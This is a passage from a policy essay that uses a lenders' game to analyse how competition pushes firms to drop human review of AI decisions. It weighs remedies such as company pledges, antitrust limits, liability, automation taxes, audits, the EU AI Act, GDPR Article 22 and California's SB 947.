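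Suppose half the lenders are willing. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 40% of the willing lenders then adopt the moral AI. These adopters earn an average of 3.5 in money, while willing lenders with an unconstrained AI earn 4.4 and selfish lenders earn 4.8. Everyone would earn 4 if nobody adopted the moral AI. The market gains overall, but selfish lenders gain most because they can drop review against an opponent that cannot respond.

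Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common. Among firms, this could happen as investors move their money or boards replace managers. The share of willing lenders then falls towards 37.5%, and adoption falls to zero. If people can only sometimes see the opponent's AI, the moral AI loses its users sooner, which leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. A small chance that a user can bypass the constraint has the opposite effect.

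A good outcome becomes possible if people may refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone, selfish or not, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Everyone earns 6, so selfish people gain no advantage. The right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome, because there are other equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

Competing lenders have no useful form of that right, because a lender can't refuse to compete with a rival for the same borrowers. The banks that buy a lender's loans and the websites that send it customers could refuse to deal with it. For the lenders themselves, the conditional commitment serves the same purpose, because it lets a lender stop cooperating with a rival that has not committed.

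### What AI companies promised in 2026

AI companies tried several kinds of promise in 2026. Most were about developing AI rather than delegating decisions to it, but they show how promises hold up among real competitors.

Anthropic had made an unconditional commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required, and the company committed to pause if those safeguards were missing. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

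Kaplan's reasoning matches the lenders' table, in which a party that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. The episode also shows that a pledge is weaker than a binding commitment, since Anthropic could change the policy itself. Yet one participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should now make such a commitment. Breaking a pledge, for whatever reason, makes the next one less reassuring to rivals.

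By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This offer is conditional, like the third choice in the table, but it is not binding, because Anthropic stated only what it expected to do. The offer also did not settle what would start or end a pause, or who would judge disputes, all of which Anthropic itself listed as points that a credible pause would have to cover.

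In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting smaller. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the first of his three steps was for companies to give independent evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, to their systems and safety practices. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this step on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it.

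A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so it risks little by going first. The evaluators could also supply the evidence that a later agreement to slow down would need. They might be even more useful for delegation, because with an employee's access they could see whether supervisors study an AI's work or simply approve it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have so far only pledged to admit evaluators, and either company could end the access if a rival pulled ahead.

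The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

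The accord is a joint pledge by the standards of the lenders' game. Its reported terms neither release the other companies if one stops complying nor make that company pay. Each company also remains free to decide how much work it hands to AI. The auditors could still help, because they are meant to check whether controls work in practice. But rivals will have trouble comparing the results if each company chooses its own auditor and tests. The regular meetings could solve that problem by producing a common standard, which a later conditional agreement could refer to.

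### When antitrust law forbids holding back

An agreement among competitors to hold back may be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the "rule of reason", but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as one.

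Commitment makes the legal problem worse. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact with notification, verification and penalties for defection is much more likely to hold, but those features also prove that an agreement exists. Felstead considers it more defensible than a formal pact for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger a pause. This arrangement resembles the mediator, though the companies' obligations would still depend on each other. A contract under which rivals pay each other for competing too hard would probably be the hardest to defend.

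Safety may not work as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Lenders defending an agreement to keep reviewers would be making a similar argument. Their agreement would not directly limit the number of loans, but it would raise costs and probably interest rates. In the lenders' game, customers receive most of the saving when both lenders drop review, so a court would have good reason to ask whether the agreement served borrowers or only the lenders.

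The strongest reply is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets courts accept a limit on competition if a legitimate joint project needs it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophes. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggests that AI companies should have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence of them. Lenders could likewise agree on how to test reviewers while each sets its own rates and lending volumes.

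The agreement should also set a minimum standard of review, not a maximum. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Lenders that agreed to review as carefully as their rivals, but no more carefully, could also be fined.

Officials disagree less about safety cooperation than the public argument suggests. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and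 saw no need for a waiver.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats, but that statement does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. By the same reasoning, two lenders would probably face much less legal risk if they exchanged examples of their AI's errors than if they promised each other to keep their reviewers.

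A company could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but general guidance is harder to find. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

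Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Congress would then set the terms of the restraint, which an antitrust exemption would leave to the companies. Antitrust law does not prevent governments from agreeing by treaty to limit the delegation of military decisions to AI, but no court can reliably hold them to such a treaty.

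## Liability and taxes that charge the delegator for the harm

Liability and taxes need no agreement between rivals, so they avoid the antitrust problem. They make a lender pay for the harm its delegation does to others, which economists call an external cost. A lender that drops review harms the applicants it wrongly refuses and, by damaging the industry's reputation, other lenders.

Suppose a lender without reviewers wrongly refuses 5% of its applicants, causing them 6 units of harm a year on the scale used in the lenders' game. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors reduce the harm to 2.4. If the lender had to compensate every victim in full, dropping review would add 3.6 to its yearly bill, which is the expected penalty L. Since L is above 3, each lender would keep its reviewers whatever its rival did.

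Here the lender pays for the applicants' losses, although the dilemma comes from losses that lenders impose on each other. Liability can still end the race, because a charge of 3.6 is more than a lender gains by dropping review, no matter who receives the money.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a lender pays for the harm its wrongful refusals cause, however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), is that a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, a lender should employ reviewers if they cost less than 3.6 a year.

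The table shows what the lender would pay if courts accepted the mere presence of a reviewer as sufficient care.

| | Effective review | Nominal review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to applicants | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Lender pays under strict liability | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Lender pays under negligence | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Negligence gives the lender a stronger reason to employ a reviewer, since a reviewer saves it 6 instead of 3.6. But a reviewer who catches nothing saves it just as much. The lender could avoid lawsuits by paying one employee to approve every refusal unread, while applicants suffered the full harm. Strict liability doesn't reward nominal review. Courts could also avoid rewarding it under negligence by asking how many errors the reviewers caught, but plaintiffs would then have to prove a number that even a well-informed rival struggles to observe.

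Strict liability has its own drawbacks. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that it also affects how much of a risky activity firms undertake, because they pay even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. This is useful if the activity is dangerous and its benefits are small. But a lender with good reviewers would still owe 2.4 a year, and might respond by approving bad loans or discouraging applications from people whose finances are hard to judge.

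A lender under strict liability would also dismiss its reviewers once the software made so few errors that the reviewers cost more than they saved. I think that is an advantage, unless human review has some value beyond correcting errors.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

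In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, though the company reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so a lender can't normally avoid paying by blaming a reviewer it employs. It might pay less if the reviewer worked for an outside contractor. If a court put two-thirds of the blame on a contractor that couldn't pay, a lender with nominal review would owe 2 instead of 6. Even strict liability would reward nominal review if courts divided blame this way.

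Juries sometimes hold the company responsible as well. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver of a Tesla and one-third to Tesla, whose Autopilot he had been using. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla made the system, though, whereas a lender may only be using a system that another company made.

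### Whether victims can make the lender pay

The penalty of 3.6 assumes that the lender compensates every victim. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the lender pays for more than 56% of the harm, and restraint is the dominant strategy only if it pays for more than 83%.

Few refused applicants are likely to get that far. They would have to suspect that the AI had made a mistake, show that they would have repaid the loan, and find a lawyer willing to take a small claim. A health insurance lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, suggests how rare challenges can be. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used an algorithm to deny elderly patients care, that more than 90% of denials were overturned on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. A federal judge let their contract claims proceed in February 2025 without deciding whether the allegations were true.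 If about 0.2% of wrongly refused borrowers recovered their losses, L would be about 0.007.

Courts could in theory make up for missing claims by raising the damages. If one victim in ten wins, awarding ten times the harm restores the full penalty. If only 0.2% of victims win, the award would have to be 500 times the harm. But the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional.

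Group lawsuits can help by combining many small claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Because the defendant is Workday, the employers that delegated the screening may not bear the cost directly.

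Liability also works only if the lender can pay for the harm. Suppose dropping review creates a 1% chance each year of harm worth 600. The expected harm is 6 a year, but a lender worth 60 can lose at most 60, so its expected cost is only 0.6 a year. Liability is therefore weakest against the rare, very large failures that cause the most concern about AI.

Insurance lets a lender pay for larger losses, but it can remove the incentive to prevent them. If an insurer charges the same premium with or without review, the lender pays nothing extra for dropping review, so L is zero. An insurer that raised the premium by 3.6 for lenders without effective review would restore the full penalty. It would have to test the reviewers itself, and it has good reason to, because it pays for the errors they miss.

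### European law in late 2026

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made harm from AI easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption in some cases that the AI had caused the harm. For example, job applicants who faced discrimination from a recruiter's AI would have found it simpler to sue, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025).

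In February 2025, the Commission said it would probably drop the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

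The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. All 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). In June, only about a third of them had published draft bills (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

The EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy reports that it now covers AI and other software. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes how it also helps claimants prove their case, through new rules on access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

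These rules will probably do little to stop lenders from dropping review. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but purely financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A wrongly refused borrower is most likely to suffer these last two harms, and so would have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law.

The directive also holds the software's maker liable, and the lender may have bought the software from someone else. A maker that expected claims would raise its price. But if lenders paid the same price with or without reviewers, they would save nothing by keeping review. To encourage review, the maker would have to offer a discount for effective review or require it in the licence.

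### A tax on automation

A tax does not depend on victims going to court. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive one that charges the delegator for the sales an industry loses when displaced workers spend less.

In the March 2026 version of their model, *N* identical firms start with the same number of tasks, all done by people at a wage *w*. A firm can hand a share α of its tasks to AI at a cost of *c* each, saving *s* = *w* − *c* per automated task. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so integrating the AI also costs (k/2)α² for every task the firm has, where *k* measures this friction.

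Displaced workers replace a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in lost sales. The firms divide total sales equally, so a firm's profit for each task it has is

π = π₀ + sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²,

where ᾱ is the average share automated across the industry and π₀ is the profit if nobody automates.

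A firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of that average. If it automates slightly more, it saves *s* per extra task, pays kα in integration costs and loses only ℓ/N in sales. The rest of the lost sales falls on its rivals. Its profit is highest where the saving equals the two costs, at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

This formula does not depend on the rivals' choices, so automating that much is a dominant strategy. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss and choose (s − ℓ)/k.

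In an example with seven firms, the wage is 1, the AI cost is 0.30, the spending share is 0.5, income replacement is 0.30 and the friction is 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.70 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35, but that firm bears only 0.05 of the loss. Each firm acting alone automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn the most if each automated 35%.

A coalition of *M* firms counts the losses its members impose on each other and chooses an automation rate of (s − Mℓ/N)/k, which is 50% with four members. The table shows the resulting profits and workers' income. Profit is measured as the gain over no automation for each task a firm has.

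| | Share of tasks automated | Profit gained | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | 0.016 | 54.5% |
| Four firms decide together | 50% for members, 65% for others | 0.028 for members, 0.046 for others | 60.5% |
| All seven decide together | 35% | 0.061 | 75.5% |

The race leaves the firms with about a quarter of the profit they could have gained and also hurts workers. The coalition helps everyone, but outsiders most. A member that left would earn 0.031 instead of 0.028, because the remaining three would still hold back somewhat. With these numbers, members of any coalition of more than three firms have a reason to leave unless the agreement ends if one of them leaves.

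Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges each firm for the harm it does to others. The right rate per automated task is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N),

or 0.30 in the example. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and costs it 0.05 in sales, so it automates 35%.

The firms might still oppose the tax. At 35% automation, each pays 0.105 for every task it has, which is more than the 0.061 it gains from automating. Each firm ends up worse off than in the race unless the government returns the revenue in equal payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates.

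The government could give the tax revenue to displaced workers instead. That would replace more of their income and reduce the lost sales, so the correct tax would fall. If all the revenue went to them, the tax would settle at 0.21, workers would recover 51% of their lost wages, and firms would automate 45.5% of tasks. Retraining might reduce the tax further by helping people find well-paid work. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

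A tax of 0.30 can become too low as AI improves. If AI produces more than a person does, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take sales from its rivals. These gains cancel out when every firm automates, but each firm still pursues them.

### Why basic income and profit taxes leave the choice unchanged

Suppose six of the seven firms automate 65% of their tasks. The seventh earns 0.045 more by automating 65% than by automating 35%. A universal basic income that added 0.10 to its sales in both cases would leave that difference unchanged. A 25% profit tax would reduce the difference to about 0.034, but automating 65% would still earn more. In the model, firms can deduct all their costs before paying this tax, so the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it.

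Both policies can still help workers. Unlike a basic income, a payment that goes only to people who have lost their jobs reduces ℓ, because it replaces income lost through automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a basic income could raise profits and attract more firms to the industry, which would widen the gap between what firms do and what is best for them jointly.

### The number of competitors

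In this model, a monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and automates 35% of its tasks. The share rises to 52.5% with two firms and 65% with seven, and it approaches 70% as the number of firms becomes very large.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. Here too, competition makes matters worse, because each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms enter. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was still in the race, so firms may continue even when the expected value of success is negative.

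In their model, if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms deciding how many tasks to automate would ignore such a commitment, because each firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also doubt that taxing or restricting developers' resources always helps, because extra resources can lead developers to spend more on safety when there are few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. According to the working paper, a public project that puts safety first could also help by encouraging private developers to be more careful.

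Only part of this carries over to lenders. A richer lender would still gain 2 if it alone dropped review, so extra money would not give it a reason to keep review. Merging the two lenders would work, since the merged firm would prefer a total of 12 to 8, and it would also have more money to pay victims. But borrowers would then face a monopoly, which could easily harm them more than the wrongful refusals did.

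### Objections to the automation tax

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, dispute the claim that automation is generally a dominant strategy. In their model, firms rent AI as they need it but must pay a team of people even when business is slow. A team earns the firm more from each additional customer than AI does, for instance by verifying or customising the work. Keeping the team is therefore more profitable than automating when demand is high, and demand is higher when other firms keep paying wages too.

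Let *d* be the share of a team that automation replaces, κ the extra profit a full team earns per unit of demand, and μ the share of wages that workers spend locally. Let *q* be the size of the market relative to payroll when every firm keeps its team. If wages are fixed, every firm keeps its team when *d* is below κq/(1 + κμ), and every firm automates when *d* is above κq. Between these limits, both outcomes are equilibria.

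With invented values of 0.4 for κ, 2 for *q* and 0.5 for μ, the limits are about 67% and 80%. If automation replaces 75% of a team, a firm is better off keeping its people if more than two-thirds of firms do so, and automating otherwise, which makes the choice a stag hunt with many players. When Banerjee and Wang let wages fall as firms automate, rehiring becomes cheaper and the range with two equilibria shrinks but does not generally disappear.

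A tax in this range may have to start high and fall later. In the example, a charge on automation of slightly more than 10% of a full team's payroll would lead a firm to rebuild its team even if all its rivals had automated. Once the others had rebuilt theirs, a firm would keep its people without the charge, provided it expected the others to do the same. Banerjee and Wang call such a measure a temporary bridge and would combine it with a tax for the remaining external cost. They warn that firms could start automating again if the government ended the measure too soon.

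The loss of demand may also be smaller than 0.35. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that positive effects on demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of the gain people spend. If the loss were only 0.10 per task, the seven firms would automate about 69%, compared with a joint optimum of 60%, and the correct tax would be about 0.09.

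In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht responds to a related essay that predicts a spiral of layoffs and falling spending. He argues that prices slow such a spiral, because they fall when supply rises and people then buy more. Prices already adjust in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but the firms' revenue depends on how much money customers spend, so lower prices help customers without restoring profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this benefit when AI raises output.

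There was little sign of a large loss of demand when the debate began. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Oxford Economics saw slowing productivity growth as evidence that AI was not yet replacing workers on a major scale. The model describes what could happen if workers were displaced faster than new work appeared. Tsoukalas has said that it is not a prophecy of economic collapse, according to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*.

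Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* accepts the argument but calls the tax "kind of milquetoast" and proposes that society coordinate investment instead. The model gives little support for this proposal, since the correct tax restores the joint optimum while leaving decisions to firms. The case for coordination would be stronger if governments could not calculate or collect the correct tax.

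### Putting a price on lost oversight

Setting the tax on lost demand requires estimates of wages, spending and income replacement for a whole industry, while setting a tax on lost oversight would require an estimate of the errors that reviewers would have corrected.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, its AI wrongly refuses 5% of them, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $500. If reviewers would catch 60% of the errors, dropping review causes $1.5 million of harm, or $15 per application. If they would catch only 10%, the harm is $2.50 per application. If they would catch 60% but the AI wrongly refuses only 1% of applicants, the harm is $3 per application. In either of the last two cases, a $15 tax would push lenders to pay for reviewers who cost much more than the harm they prevent.

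A tax on every unreviewed decision would also miss decisions that people review only in name. A better tax would charge for the errors that remain after review. A regulator could estimate these by requiring lenders to approve a small random sample of applicants they had decided to refuse, then counting how many repaid. At $500 per wrongful refusal, a lender would owe $2.5 million a year if the sample implied 5,000 without review, and $1 million if it implied 2,000 with review. Reviewing only in name would not lower the tax, and the tax would fall automatically as the AI improved.

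Such a tax resembles strict liability, but it doesn't require victims to discover the error or go to court. The lender would lose money on some of the sampled loans, and the results could take several years to become clear. The tax revenue would also go to the government unless it found a way to compensate the applicants.

The tax should cover only the damage from wrongful refusals, including the damage to trust in lenders generally. When lender A drops review alone, its rival B loses 5, but part of that loss comes from borrowers who moved to A for a lower interest rate. Those borrowers are better off, so taxing A for attracting them would penalise ordinary competition.

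Liability and taxes work much less well for the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. We can estimate what a wrongful refusal costs an applicant, but nobody has comparable figures for the cost to a society when its institutions slowly lose the ability to correct their AI systems. The harm may appear only after the responsible firms have closed or the skilled reviewers have retired. And no authority could collect such a tax from states that compete to delegate military decisions.

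## Mandated human review as a coordination device

A government can also order lenders to keep human review and fine those that do not. The fine changes a lender's payoffs just as a tax would. Because the order is public, it also changes what lenders expect of each other. A and B both know about the order, each knows that the other knows, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. Common knowledge matters whenever a lender's best choice depends on what it thinks its rival will do.

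### Fines and audit odds

Suppose an inspector audits each lender with a fixed chance each year and fines it 10 if it has dropped review. The expected penalty L is then 10 times the chance of an audit. The table uses the stag-hunt condition q ≥ 3 − L.

| Chance of an audit | Expected penalty L | How sure a lender must be that its rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Even certainty is not enough |
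| 20% | 2 | 100% |
| 22% | 2.2 | 80% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 28% | 2.8 | 20% |
| Above 30% | Above 3 | It complies regardless |

A 20% chance is just enough to remove the gain from cheating, since a lender that is certain its rival will comply then earns 6 whether it complies or cheats. At 25%, a lender complies if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply.

These odds assume that inspectors never make mistakes. If they recognise purely nominal review only half the time, a 25% chance of an audit deters it no more than a 12.5% chance would with perfect inspectors. L is then 1.25, and the lenders face a prisoner's dilemma again. False accusations also weaken the deterrent. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of the cheats they audit but also fine 10% of the honest lenders they audit. The audit chance needed to remove the gain from cheating rises from 20% to 25%, and an honest lender pays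 an average of 0.25 a year in undeserved fines.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save on inspectors by raising fines. A fine of 50 with a 5% chance of an audit gives the same L as a fine of 10 with a 25% chance. But a fine of 50 could ruin a lender worth 60, and regulators may hesitate to impose it.

Audits that are too rare to deter cheating on their own can still help patient rivals cooperate. With a 10% chance of an audit, the expected fine cancels half of the gain from cheating, which lowers the discount factor that a grim trigger requires from 0.5 to 0.25.

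A regulator short of inspectors could also audit the lenders unequally. To make compliance the best choice for each lender whatever the other does, it must give both a yearly audit chance above 30%, which means more than 0.6 audits a year in total. If it instead announces a 31% chance for A and 21% for B, A still complies whatever B does. B knows this, and a 21% chance is enough to make B comply when A does. This takes only 0.52 audits a year, although B's lighter treatment could look unfair unless the lenders swapped places from time to time.

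### Law as a focal point

When the chance of an audit is between 20% and 30%, there are two equilibria, one in which both sides comply and one in which both cheat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people in such situations look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to everyone. He asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. The legal scholar Richard McAdams later argued that law can create focal points. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, drivers had a reason to obey even without police, because they expected everyone else to switch.

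McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in 2005 with a game in which the players' interests partly conflicted. A message favouring one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a random device had chosen the message. A human messenger had a significantly stronger effect only if chosen on merit.

A focal point can't replace an adequate fine. With a 15% chance of an audit, a lender that fully trusts its rival to comply earns 6.5 by cheating but only 6 by complying. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu argues that inspectors and judges are players too, so a law may change nothing if nobody expects them to enforce it.

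The fine is usually public, but lenders have to guess the chance of an audit. If their private estimates differ slightly, the global-games reasoning described earlier predicts that they will comply only when that chance is above 25%. Publishing the audit rate would remove the uncertainty, and the mandate could then lead lenders to comply at 22%. Publicity is also risky, because if a cut in the inspection budget is widely reported, every lender learns that its rivals have less to fear.

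A focal point also has to be clear. If the rule is "Spend five minutes on every refusal", lenders have little doubt about what a rival will do, but they could comply with oversight in name only. Requiring them to "review refusals effectively" describes the real aim, though two lenders may disagree about what it requires.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on the vaguer kind of rule. It classes assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it would cover both lenders. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions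 for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to examine every refusal or sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender with 40 reviewers and a rival with two could therefore both claim to comply.

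These duties were due to apply to lenders from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that late technical standards and slow preparations by member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,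 argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

A public postponement also coordinates lenders, but it leads them to delay review. Every lender now knows that its rivals face no fine under these articles before December 2027. A lender that hired reviewers for August 2026 has to pay them for sixteen months while its rivals wait, and it may be slower to prepare for the next deadline. The new dates should help because they are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear. But Legal 500 also notes that systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so lenders have a reason to install unreviewed systems before then.

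The fines may also be too small. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. If a large lender's payoff of 6 is its profit, and that profit is a fifth of its turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover comes to 0.9. Even if the lender paid that every year, it would gain by dropping review while its rivals kept it. An order to stop using the system could hurt it much more.

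### The GDPR and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The exceptions are broad. A firm may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the firm must let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A lender relying on contract or consent therefore has to review only the refusals that applicants challenge. If applicants challenge 2% of refusals, the other 98% can go unreviewed.

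A lender that doesn't qualify for an exception might try to avoid the rule by adding a nominal reviewer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A lender that simply follows the score therefore can't take the whole process outside Article 22 by having an employee sign off.

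### California's law on dismissals

California's new law specifies more precisely what a reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer may not use output that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

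The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of their data. Dismissed workers can therefore help detect violations, whereas rejected loan applicants may never learn that software made the decision.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If careful corroboration costs $300 per case, the penalty alone makes corroboration worthwhile only when the chance of having to pay is above 60%. Other provisions strengthen the deterrent. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

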